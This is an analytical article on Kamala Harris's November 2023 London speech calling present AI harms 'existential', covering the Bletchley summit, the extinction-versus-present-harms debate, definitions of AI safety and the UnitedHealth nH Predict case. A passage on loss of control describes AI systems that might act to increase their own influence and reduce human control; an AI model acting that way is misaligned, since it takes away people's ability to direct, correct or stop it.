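# Kamala Harris's November 2023 London speech on "existential" AI threats

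## The summit, the speaker and the dispute over AI risk in late 2023

On 1 November 2023, US Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech on artificial intelligence at the US Embassy in London. Britain's AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park that day, and she joined it the next day. She argued that harms AI was already doing to individuals can be existential for them, so AI safety must cover the "full spectrum" of risk, from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals. The speech lasted sixteen minutes, according to the White House transcript, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Bilbassy-Charters (2023), in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023*, put the audience at around 250.

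### The terms

Researchers had used the word "existential" in a narrow sense for two decades. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified dangers by how many people they threaten (scope) and how badly each person would suffer (intensity), with probability as a separate measure. Scope can be personal, local or global. Intensity can be endurable, if the victims can recover or cope, or terminal, if the outcome destroys them or cripples them for good. For example, the theft of a car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Bostrom reserved the term "existential risk" for dangers that are both global and terminal, where a bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

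On this definition, an existential disaster can also be one that humanity survives in a permanently stunted condition. Suffering on a vast scale does not qualify by itself. Bostrom excluded a world war with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style regime that lasted ten years, since humanity could eventually recover from either. He classed death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence as terminal for the person, but put them in a separate category from existential risk. Harris's use of the word did not follow that distinction.

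A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths, whether or not humanity survives. Bostrom judged a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan too small to be existential, but it would still be a catastrophe.

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. *Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper for the summit, described two ways this could happen. People might hand over more and more decisions because AI systems are cheaper or work better than humans, until taking those decisions back becomes very hard. Or the systems might act to increase their own influence and reduce human control. A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026 calls the first "passive" loss of control and the second "active". How much harm would follow depends on what the system can do. According to the briefing, some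 experts see an existential risk if an AI gained control of weapons or financial systems. Experts disagreed sharply in 2023 about how likely any of this was, as *Frontier AI* acknowledged.

### The two camps

People who worried about AI disagreed publicly in 2023 over which dangers deserved attention first. The best-known text from those who put extinction first was the *Statement on AI Risk*, released on 30 May by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. In one 22-word sentence, the signatories called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed, as Roose reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and the heads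 of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose that the statement was deliberately short so that people who disagreed about particular risks or remedies could all sign it. As a result, it did not explain how extinction would come about.

The case for putting extinction risk first was precautionary. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks pointed out that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, and argued for setting up institutions before AI caught governments off guard. In the same release, the centre also called it crucial to address the harms that people around the world were already suffering, so at least in this official version, giving priority to extinction risk did not involve denying other harms.

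Those who put present harms first had made their case two months earlier. In March the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and their co-authors on a well-known critique of language models replied in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the harms of AI were "real and present" and followed from the acts of people and corporations. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." In August Hanna (2023) made the same case to general readers in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus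 on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, asking for regulation grounded in research on real harms.

Harris's argument in London was very close to one that had circulated about six months earlier among people much more hostile to the AI companies than the White House was. That spring Hinton, who had just left Google to warn about AI, said on CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, answered him in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*. She found it stunning that anyone could deny that harms to Black people, women, disabled people and precarious workers were existential, and she took Hinton to mean that they were not existential to him. She thought the danger lay in the handful of corporations that control the technology, and that talk of superintelligence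 was a distraction from them.

In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) trace much of the dispute over AI risk to a disagreement about probability. People who fear extinction generally think that continued progress will eventually allow someone to build autonomous systems that nobody can control. Their critics think the chance of this is negligible or nil for the foreseeable future. The two sides also differ in values. Work on extinction tends to aim at benefiting the greatest number of people, including future generations, while work on present harms tends to favour those who already carry the heaviest burdens. Critics said that talk of extinction drew regulators' and funders' scarce attention away from people already being harmed. Its defenders answered that no method yet existed for keeping a powerful system's goals compatible with human ones, and that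 fixing today's algorithms alone might do little to prevent a catastrophe.

Bristow and colleagues stress that these descriptions are stereotypes, and many researchers rejected the division. The camps overlap, disagree internally and leave out many positions. People in both want stronger regulation, doubt that technology companies take responsibility seriously and worry about competitive pressure. Bristow and colleagues also object to calling bias a "short term" risk, because it will not disappear soon, and to reserving the word "safety" for extinction, because this implies that discrimination by a police algorithm is not a safety issue for the person it affects. Even Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind and signed the extinction statement, gave the two kinds of risk equal importance in an interview before the summit.

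### Sunak's summit

Rishi Sunak, Britain's Conservative prime minister, took up the subject as the extinction warnings reached their height. He met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), and in June, days after the one-sentence statement, he announced a global summit during a visit to the White House. He may have had several motives. In ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023), his envoy Joe White said that Sunak concentrated on existential risk to avoid duplicating work under way elsewhere, for instance in the G7 group of rich democracies. Other observers thought he was trying to attract technology companies and recover influence after Brexit. Gill (2023), in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, thought that Sunak, with perhaps a year left in office,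 might be looking for a legacy, but that he should also be taken at his word, since a summit on AI was unlikely to win many votes.

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants and the public, set out the summit's scope. It defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models of the day. In late 2023 this meant mainly large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. GovAI's *Frontier AI Regulation* instead defined frontier models as those that could have capabilities sufficient to severely threaten public safety. The UK definition did not include danger, which the summit's agenda addressed separately.

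That agenda had two subjects, misuse (for example, using AI to help carry out a biological or cyber attack) and loss of control over advanced systems. The government thought misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation were better left to existing international processes and each country's domestic policy. It denied that it was minimising these issues, and said that a useful discussion had to be small, with around 100 participants. Its five objectives were a shared understanding of frontier risks, a process for international collaboration, safety measures for individual organisations, joint research, and a demonstration of what safe AI could do for good.

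The same document describes AI safety itself much more broadly. Officials noted that the term had no universally agreed definition and proposed "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI". These harms could be deliberate or accidental, could be physical, psychological or economic, and could affect individuals, groups, nations or the world. Harris asked for little more than this in her speech on 1 November. On paper, she and the summit's hosts differed less over the meaning of "AI safety" than over which parts of it the two-day meeting at Bletchley Park should cover.

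Sunak made his public case on 26 October at the Royal Society in London. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he discussed the technology's benefits, then its potential use in chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, fraud and child sexual abuse, and finally "the most unlikely but extreme cases", in which humanity could "lose control of AI completely". He quoted the extinction statement in full. He said that this was nothing to lose sleep over at present and that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued for acting anyway because the consequences would be incredibly serious and many of the biggest developers were themselves giving the warning.

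Sunak declined to "rush to regulate" and instead announced an AI Safety Institute, a government body to test new models for everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. He also proposed an international expert panel inspired by the one on climate change. Press accounts focused on the alarming passages of his speech. Heale (2023), in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, suggested "Dr Doom" as a nickname for the prime minister. The full speech is more hedged, and it includes present harms in the new institute's work, although the summit agenda left them out.

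### Harris and the White House

By then, Harris had worked publicly on AI policy for six months. On 4 May 2023 she and senior officials met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, and President Biden dropped in. The White House (2023) summarised the message as a need to mitigate "both the current and potential risks" of AI to individuals, society and national security. In her *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs* (2023), Harris told the companies they had an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" for the safety of their products. She connected the subject with her time as Attorney General of California, when she worked to protect older people from online scammers and women and girls from online harassment.

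In July she brought together consumer, labour and civil rights leaders, including the heads of the American trade union federation AFL-CIO and of AARP, which represents older Americans. They described women who lost job interviews because of a biased algorithm, older people whom fraudsters had targeted using AI, and warehouse workers who skipped breaks because automated trackers monitored them. The White House reported that Harris rejected what she called a "false choice" between innovation and protection, a phrase she repeated in London.

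The administration also obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, which the Gradient Institute (2023), a research body, dates to 21 July. These included reporting weaknesses found in AI models and keeping the models secure from bad actors. Harris's office credited her with helping to obtain the commitments. In London, she described them as an initial step and called for legislation.

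Harris's office also influenced the summit's guest list and worked to ensure that civil society leaders received invitations, according to an anonymous source in ITPro Today's report. One of the leaders expected at Bletchley was Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who had attended the July meeting. Harris had been raising present harms alongside future ones since May, so she is unlikely to have improvised the theme of the London speech.

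On 30 October, two days before Harris spoke, Biden signed an executive order on AI. ITPro Today summarised its aims as preventing the technology from worsening bias, displacing workers and undermining national security, and contrasted this with Sunak's "doomsday scenarios". The contrast is real, but the order also addressed a catastrophic risk by directing agencies that fund life-science projects to take steps against the use of AI to engineer dangerous biological materials. Harris explained in London that developers would have to give the government the results of their safety tests, and that the administration would create a reporting programme for unsafe uses of AI in hospitals. American policy already covered both catastrophic risks and more immediate harms when she arrived. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) presented her announcements in London as building on the order.

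### Timeline, 26 October to 2 November 2023

- 26 October: Sunak speaks at the Royal Society. His government announces its discussion paper on frontier AI in the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023). Harris confirms that she will attend the summit, and the White House announces a "major policy speech" in London for 1 November.
- 30 October: Biden signs the executive order. The G7 countries publish a voluntary code of conduct for companies that build AI systems.
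- 31 October: Harris's trip to Britain begins. The British government updates its introduction to the summit.
- 1 November: The summit opens. Its sessions include a discussion of loss of control, which officials record in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023). Harris starts speaking at the embassy shortly before 1:45 pm. Reuters' *US Vice President Harris calls for action on "full spectrum" of AI* (2023) carries the news abroad. Sunak receives her at Downing Street in the early evening.
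- 2 November: Harris attends the summit and, in *Remarks by Vice President Harris in Press Gaggle* (2023), praises Sunak for bringing the participants together. Sunak gives his own account of the meeting in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In the chair's statement, the UK government reports that participants found misuse, loss of control and possible leaps in capability particularly pressing.

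## What Harris said and how her argument works

### The speech in order

Harris told her audience that she would speak "more broadly" than at the summit about the principles behind American policy. According to the White House transcript, she began with AI's possible benefits, such as new medicines, better harvests and help against climate change. She then said AI could also cause "profound harm". Her examples were cyberattacks on a scale nobody had yet seen and AI-designed biological weapons that "could endanger the lives of millions". She said people often called these the existential threats of AI because they could endanger the existence of humanity. She called them profound and said they demanded global action.

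The passage that made the speech known came next. Harris said there were "additional threats" that were already causing harm and that "to many people, also feel existential". She gave four examples, each as a question:

- A faulty algorithm removes an older man from his health plan. Is that not existential for him?
- An abusive partner threatens a woman with explicit deepfake photographs. Is that not existential for her?
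- A young father goes to prison for something he did not do, because of biased facial recognition. Is that not existential for his family?
- People around the world cannot tell fact from fiction because of a flood of AI-enabled disinformation. Is that not existential for democracy?

Real cases resemble these examples to varying degrees, but Harris named none of them. She went straight from the questions to defining AI safety. "Accordingly", she said, it had to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals, communities, institutions and the most vulnerable. AI would be "truly safe" only if governments and others managed all of these dangers.

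Most of what followed was about policy. Harris recalled her mother, a cancer researcher at a publicly funded university, from whom she had learned that innovation could save lives. She described the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 statement of principles, and Biden's executive order of two days earlier. She also made four main announcements, which the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) describes in more detail:

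- **US AI Safety Institute.** The Commerce Department would set it up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency. It would evaluate dangerous capabilities in AI models and write technical guidance on matters such as labelling AI-generated content, discrimination by algorithms and privacy.
- **Draft rules for federal use of AI.** Where a use of AI affected people's rights or safety, agencies would have to assess its impact, monitor the risks, consult the public and offer a way to appeal. The draft covered health, employment, benefits, law enforcement and immigration, among other fields.
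- **Military AI.** Thirty countries had joined a declaration that the United States first made in February 2023. Its norms include legal review of military AI, proper training for personnel and compliance with the laws of war. Britain, France, Germany and Japan had joined, but China and Russia had not.
- **Foundation money.** Ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Open Society, had committed more than $200 million to work on AI in the public interest. This was private money, for purposes such as protecting democracy, supporting workers and making AI more transparent.

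These measures addressed her four examples unevenly. The draft federal rules came closest to addressing the health plan and the wrongful imprisonment, since they would let people appeal against harmful decisions. However, they applied only to federal agencies, not to private insurers or city police forces. Labels on synthetic images may help viewers tell what is real, but they do little for a woman whose partner is threatening to send such images to people she knows. On catastrophic threats, the new institute would study dangerous capabilities, and developers would have to give the government their safety test results.

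Harris then turned to the companies, fifteen of which had made voluntary commitments by this time. She called these commitments a "minimum" baseline, repeating the word. She said that without regulation and strong oversight, some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers' wellbeing, the safety of communities and the stability of democracies. She wanted Congress to pass laws to strengthen AI safety "without stifling innovation", though she did not name a bill. She added that existing privacy and consumer protection laws already applied to AI companies.

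The transcript has about 1,740 words, and Harris spent 56 of them on catastrophic threats.

| Part of the speech | Words | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of AI, near the start and at the end | 83 | 5% |
| Catastrophic threats | 56 | 3% |
| Threats that "feel existential", with the four questions | 119 | 7% |
| Definition of AI safety | 55 | 3% |
| New legislation and existing law | 131 | 8% |
| Greetings, other policy, announcements and the rest | about 1,300 | 74% |

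Harris spent about twice as many words on present harms as on catastrophic threats. This is weak evidence of her priorities, because describing what happened to four sets of people takes longer than naming two kinds of weapon. The argument about existential threats, together with the definition, took up only two minutes and 230 words, or about 13% of the speech. The rest was a fairly ordinary speech about American AI policy.

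### The argument in steps

Harris made her argument with a remark about how people feel, four rhetorical questions and the word "accordingly". Written out in full, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A threat is existential relative to whoever or whatever it threatens.
2. A person, a family or a democracy can be the thing under threat, just as humanity can.
3. AI already poses existential threats to some people, families and democracies.
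4. AI safety has to deal with threats from AI that are existential for anyone, and not only with those that are existential for humanity.
5. AI safety therefore has to cover threats to individuals and institutions as well as threats to humanity.

Harris's argument depends on two premises she never stated outright: that existential threats are relative, and that AI safety has to cover all of them.

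Harris's claim that existential threats are relative is easier to defend. Scholars of international relations have long made a similar claim, as Eroukhmanoff explains in *Securitisation Theory*. They call the thing that needs protection the "referent object". In military affairs it is the state, but in other fields it can be a group's identity, an ecosystem or an endangered species. What counts as an existential threat depends on which of these is in danger. On this view, a democracy can face an existential threat. But all of these objects are larger than one person, so Harris stretched the idea when she applied it to a man's health insurance.

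Bostrom's classification of risks includes much the same idea under another name. He calls a risk terminal if it would destroy its victims or cripple them for good, and such a risk can threaten a single person. He could therefore agree with Harris that AI may destroy a person's life, but call this a personal terminal risk rather than an existential one. He keeps the categories apart because they differ in scale. From the perspective of humankind as a whole, he wrote, even the worst disasters in history are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Harris was asking her audience to consider the victim's perspective instead.

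Harris's examples vary in how well they meet Bostrom's test for a terminal harm. Losing health cover may kill a man who needs expensive treatment, but another man might get it back with one telephone call. A life sentence for a crime he did not commit would be terminal for the father, but he could recover from a few days in a cell, though that would still be a serious wrong. The threat of deepfake abuse is harder to classify because the harm depends largely on what the partner does next.

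Harris's example about democracy is closest to the narrow meaning of existential risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which ranks AI risks from individual harms upward, reserves its top category for threats from which humanity could never recover its full potential, including a stable totalitarian regime that nobody could remove. Disinformation might conceivably contribute to such an outcome, but Harris described a public that cannot tell what is true, which is much less final.

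Harris's wording also shifts. She introduced the additional threats as ones that "feel existential" to many people, which is a claim about their state of mind and hard to dispute. A moment later she asked "is that not existential for him?", inviting the audience to agree that the threat really is existential. But a person can feel that his life is over when it is not. Her argument depends on the stronger claim, which the rhetorical question let her suggest without quite asserting it. A White House press release from the same day, *In Major Speech, VP Harris Outlines Administration's Vision*, included a New York Times headline that dropped the distinction, "Existential Harm From A.I.? It's Already Here, Says Harris".

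Most of the disagreement is over the premise that AI safety must cover whatever is existential for anyone. Someone who wanted to reserve the term "AI safety" for catastrophes could accept everything Harris said about the four examples and still reject this premise. On that view, AI safety is a separate field because it deals with dangers that could affect everybody at once, and a danger to one person, however terrible for them, belongs to insurance law, policing or the courts. Harris did not answer this objection in her four questions, because she did not explain why it is useful to group both kinds of danger together. Academic writers have explained this, both before and after her speech.

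### Millions of deaths and the end of humanity

Harris used the word "existential" six times. Five were in the passage about present harms, where she extended it to individuals, a family and a democracy. The other was in her description of catastrophic threats, where she also used it more loosely than researchers do.

A weapon that killed ten million people would be among the worst disasters in history, but more than 99% of humanity would survive. Under the narrow definition, it would be a catastrophic risk rather than an existential one, unless it set off something from which civilisation could never recover. Biological weapons can meet the narrow definition, and Bostrom listed an engineered "doomsday virus" among the ways humanity might end. However, Harris went from weapons that endanger millions to "the very existence of humanity" within one sentence, as if the two were the same.

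Harris did not mention loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, although it was on the agenda at Bletchley Park. Her catastrophic examples involve people using AI as a weapon, and her others involve AI systems making mistakes or being abused. Loss of control was central to the case for treating advanced AI as a danger to the whole species, so a listener who knew the subject only from Harris would not have learned why some researchers feared AI itself and not just its misuse.

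Harris's usage stretches "existential" to cover harms ranging from one man's loss of health insurance to the death of everyone on Earth. Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat*, a 2023 essay by an ethicist, had already applied the word to something other than extinction. It argued that AI was existential in a philosophical sense, because people who leave their judgements to algorithms gradually lose the ability to judge for themselves. The essay did not extend the word to the kinds of harm Harris described, treating deepfakes and biased decisions as big problems but "hardly cataclysmic".

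Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, trace a similar expansion in the word "safety" and find that it has had both benefits and drawbacks. If "existential" applies to any harm that ruins a person's life, the word probably becomes less useful for comparing dangers, because governments still need another term for harms that would kill everyone.

### Including a harm and giving it priority

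Even if every step of Harris's argument holds, it establishes only that AI safety should include both kinds of harm, not how much money, staff or political attention each should receive. Harris did not say that they deserved equal priority. Her phrase was "consider and address", which a government could do while spending nine-tenths of its AI safety budget on either kind.

To use invented numbers to illustrate the difficulty, suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes that cost the same next year.

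- A biosecurity programme would reduce the risk that somebody uses AI to make a weapon that kills 10 million people. Without the programme, the chance of this in the coming year is 1 in 1,000. The programme would cut that chance by a tenth.
- An insurance programme would correct a faulty algorithm. Without the correction, the algorithm is certain to take health cover away from 5,000 people who are entitled to it, and 50 of them will die as a result.

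These numbers are hypothetical. The usual way to compare the programmes is to multiply the size of each harm by its probability. A 1 in 1,000 chance of 10 million deaths amounts to 10,000 expected deaths, and cutting that chance by a tenth saves 1,000 expected lives. The insurance programme saves 50 lives and protects another 4,950 people from a serious but non-fatal harm. If only deaths count, the biosecurity programme is 20 times better. If five wrongful losses of cover count as much as one death, the insurance programme is slightly better, saving the equivalent of 1,040 lives to the biosecurity programme's 1,000.

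The answer also depends heavily on the probability and on how many people would die:

| Chance of the attack in the coming year | Deaths if it happens | Expected lives that the biosecurity programme saves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 10 million | 50 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 million | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8 billion | 8,000 |
| 1 in 16 million | 8 billion | 50 |

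For an attack that kills 10 million people, the two programmes save equal numbers of lives when the chance is 1 in 20,000. For one that kills everybody, they save equal numbers when the chance is 1 in 16 million. Harris lost this distinction by illustrating existential threats with weapons that endanger millions. Eight billion deaths is 800 times as many as 10 million, even before counting the future generations who would never be born.

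People who put extinction first have a strong reply based on this arithmetic. If the possible loss is large enough, a small reduction in its small probability can outweigh a certain benefit to thousands. They can add that extinction leaves no chance to learn from mistakes. Bostrom argued that humanity learned to cope with earthquakes, wars and epidemics by trial and error, because such disasters have happened many times. He also thought uncertainty about whether a danger is real was no excuse for ignoring it, because people still have to act on their best current estimate.

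The other side's best reply is that those estimates are unreliable. Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argue in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that such figures make speculation look more precise than it is. In the invented example, nobody could tell from experience whether the true chance was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, yet the first figure favours one programme and the second favours the other. The claim that the programme would cut the chance by a tenth is just as uncertain. By contrast, officials can measure the harm from the insurance algorithm before and after they correct it.

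This objection weakens the arithmetic but does not remove the danger. A government that refuses to estimate the risk of a catastrophe and spends nothing on it has in effect treated the risk as negligible. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) agrees that there is little empirical evidence about the chance of an AI catastrophe and that experts' subjective judgement may be the best evidence available. But he points out that policymakers have other tools for handling uncertainty and can ask experts for more than probabilities.

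The other side can also appeal to justice. The father in Harris's example is an identifiable person whom the state has locked up by mistake, and the state owes him his freedom even if the same money could reduce a larger risk elsewhere. Most people would find it strange to tell him that his release was a lower priority because it would prevent fewer expected deaths. This seems to be the strongest reason for attending to present harms even where preventing catastrophes would save more lives in expectation. However, it depends on who caused the harm and what they owe the victim, not on whether the harm is existential, so it would apply just as strongly to a man whom the police had wrongly held for one night.

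Governments rarely face a choice as stark as the one in the example, and some work reduces both kinds of risk. If developers had to test their models before release, the tests could reveal bias as well as dangerous capabilities. But correcting an insurer's algorithm does nothing to stop a biological attack, so officials still have to choose how to spend their time, and Harris's definition doesn't help them do that.

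### Lazar and Nelson

In July 2023, less than four months before the speech, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson published "AI safety on whose terms?" in the journal Science. Nelson had been acting director of the White House's science office and had led work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which Harris cited in London. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar summarises the article as an argument against a narrow technical approach to AI safety and for a sociotechnical one. A sociotechnical approach studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. For facial recognition, this would mean looking at how police officers use a match as well as how often the software is wrong.

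*The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) quotes the central claim. Lazar and Nelson wrote that people use unchecked digital technologies to pursue power and profit at the expense of human rights, social justice and democracy. They concluded: "Making advanced AI safe means understanding and mitigating risks to those values, too."

Harris arrived at a similar definition, and her warning about companies that put profit before their customers' wellbeing resembles the article's reasoning, but she argued for the definition differently. According to the passage Albergotti quotes, AI threatens certain values, and a system cannot be safe while it damages them. This argument does not depend on calling anything existential. It avoids the problem with the word "feel" and explains better than Harris's four questions why a threat to democracy should count as a matter of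 safety. It also places more of the blame on those who build and profit from AI, whereas three of Harris's four examples concern individuals' misfortunes.

The wide definition was not new to the administration either. Wang (2024) notes in *Contesting AI Safety* that the Blueprint had already treated discrimination and bias as part of making AI systems safe and effective. Nelson saw the speech as a continuation of earlier policy. She told Albergotti it had made clear that the American approach included a broader definition, from young people's mental health to fraud against older people and the surveillance of workers. None of these three examples is in the transcript. Harris did mention workers' rights, and the fact sheet included a project against fraudulent calls that use cloned voices, so Nelson was probably describing the administration's policy as a whole, and her general point about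 the definition is accurate.

Data & Society's *Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2026) cites the article for the claim that only a sociotechnical approach can limit the present and potential dangers of advanced AI.

### Harding and Kirk-Giannini

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) gave the most thorough defence of a definition like Harris's. In *What Is AI Safety?*, they argue that a research project belongs to AI safety if, and only if, it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Under this definition, which they call the Safety Conception, work on bias, invasions of privacy and misinformation counts as AI safety, just as work on terrorism or uncontrolled AI systems does.

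They compare it with two narrower definitions. The Catastrophic Conception limits AI safety mainly to catastrophic harms from future systems. The Engineering Conception limits it to work that uses the methods of safety engineering, which identifies hazards in engineered systems such as aircraft and estimates how likely they are. They ask what a definition of AI safety is for, and answer that it should explain why the research already called AI safety forms a single field and should help reduce the harm that AI does.

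They point out that much of the field's central work applies to all kinds of risk. A language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for making a bomb because the text used to train it contained both. Research on how to make models resist attack, or on what happens inside them, is not only about catastrophes. Some catastrophic scenarios are also larger versions of familiar problems. For example, AI might permanently deprive people of political power by undermining the democratic processes it is already distorting. Harris's question about democracy fits this point.

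Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a field should choose projects by how much harm they are likely to prevent. If it considers only catastrophic harms, it will neglect some useful projects and exclude some useful experts. They also think technical work on existing systems is easier to do, and that it is easier to tell whether it has succeeded. A narrow definition might also let companies talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

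This part of their case is less convincing. Choosing projects purely by the harm they prevent would, almost by definition, prevent more harm than following another rule if people could judge the merits of very different projects, but the example of the two programmes shows how hard that is. Real institutions also respond to pressure. The victims of a faulty algorithm can complain to a newspaper or a member of Congress, unlike the victims of a future catastrophe, so a body responsible for both might gradually neglect the catastrophe. Supporters of a narrow definition could argue that a separate field prevents this by dividing the labour.

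Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider the worry that a wide definition of AI safety would draw effort away from catastrophic risks. They answer that work on those risks would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it proved to be the best way to reduce harm. They suspect that it is not the best way, but their definition does not depend on this. They also say explicitly, as Harris did not, that including a harm in AI safety does not settle how important it is.

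Their definition is narrower than Harris's in one respect. They distinguish reducing harm from doing justice to people AI has already harmed, and they treat proposals for accountability as aimed primarily at justice. Questions about who may legitimately hold power over others also fall largely outside their definition of AI safety. So the wrongly imprisoned father's strongest claim, that the state must free him and answer for its mistake, is not mainly a question of AI safety even on this broad definition, though preventing the next wrongful arrest would be.

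Like Lazar and Nelson, Harding and Kirk-Giannini do not rely on the claim that present harms are existential. If AI safety means preventing harm from AI, a wrongful arrest qualifies simply because it is a harm. Harris could have reached her definition in the same way. The word "existential" added urgency, since it had come to mean the kind of danger for which heads of government hold summits. By applying it to a man who had lost his health plan, she claimed some of that urgency for his case. This made the speech effective, but it also made her argument depend on a disputed use of the word that her conclusion did not require.

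### How researchers use the term

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also distinguish the definition that people in a field would give if asked from the one that guides what they do. They think many AI safety researchers would accept the broad definition but act as if the narrow one were true. Similarly, the British government had a broad definition in 2023 but a narrow summit agenda.

Studies of published research disagree about how broad the field is, largely because they define it differently. For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, from a search they completed on the day Harris spoke. They sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, which can make a system unreliable, and the smallest included the few papers that discussed existential risk directly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded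 that AI safety should be a broad field open to people with different motives, but stressed that they did not want to diminish the importance of existential risk. Their method favoured breadth, since they searched for words such as "robust" and did not systematically cover the online forums where many people concerned about extinction publish.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) instead began with a narrow definition centred on highly capable systems, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, and identified 2,182 as safety research. Only 11% of these mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of papers on AI ethics. Eight of the safety papers mentioned race, the issue behind Harris's example of biased facial recognition. Research aimed directly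 at catastrophe was also scarce. Papers on controlling AI systems, deception by AI systems, tests for dangerous capabilities and biological risk made up 1.3% of the total. Most of the rest studied how models work, how to attack them or how to train them to behave as intended.

Silva and Oduro go further than Harris, arguing that the line between a catastrophe and a mere bias depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is. Under Bostrom's scheme, the line depends on how many people are at risk, which is in itself a neutral principle. Silva and Oduro's figures cannot show which principle researchers follow, because researchers seldom explain in an abstract why they left a subject out. The figures do suggest that Harris's definition was a proposal to change the field rather than a description of it.

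## What the record shows about the harms she named

Harris said that all four harms were already happening. By November 2023, reporters, researchers or courts had documented some version of each, but few of the cases fit her wording exactly. Some involved a related but different harm, and some involved software that was not AI in the usual sense.

### Health cover

Harris spoke of an older man who lost his health plan because of "a faulty AI algorithm". The best-known American lawsuit on the subject concerns nH Predict, a tool owned by the insurer UnitedHealth. Patients and their families sued on 14 November 2023, thirteen days after the speech, so Harris cannot have had it in mind. Her staff may have known about the tool, since the health news site STAT had published an investigation of it in March.

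The plaintiffs had Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers sell as an alternative to Medicare, the federal programme for older and disabled people. Each asked UnitedHealth to pay for post-acute care, such as a stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital, and UnitedHealth eventually refused each request. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), nH Predict estimates how much care a patient will need by comparing them with similar patients. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth put this estimate ahead of the advice of patients' doctors and threatened to dismiss employees who departed from the estimate.

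The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (Potter, 2026), an account by a critic of the insurance industry. Lokken's family paid for almost a year of further care until he died. He fits Harris's example in age and in the kind of software involved, but he kept his plan, and his insurer refused to pay for one course of treatment. That can be as dangerous as losing coverage altogether, and some of the other plaintiffs say that patients who went without care got worse or died.

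The plaintiffs allege that patients who appealed a denial won more than 90% of the time, which reports of the case often describe as a 90% error rate for nH Predict. Potter adds that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, if UnitedHealth denied 10,000 claims, 20 patients would appeal and about 18 would win. Nobody would have reviewed the other 9,980 denials, which might be mostly right or mostly wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, although some will be too ill to try.

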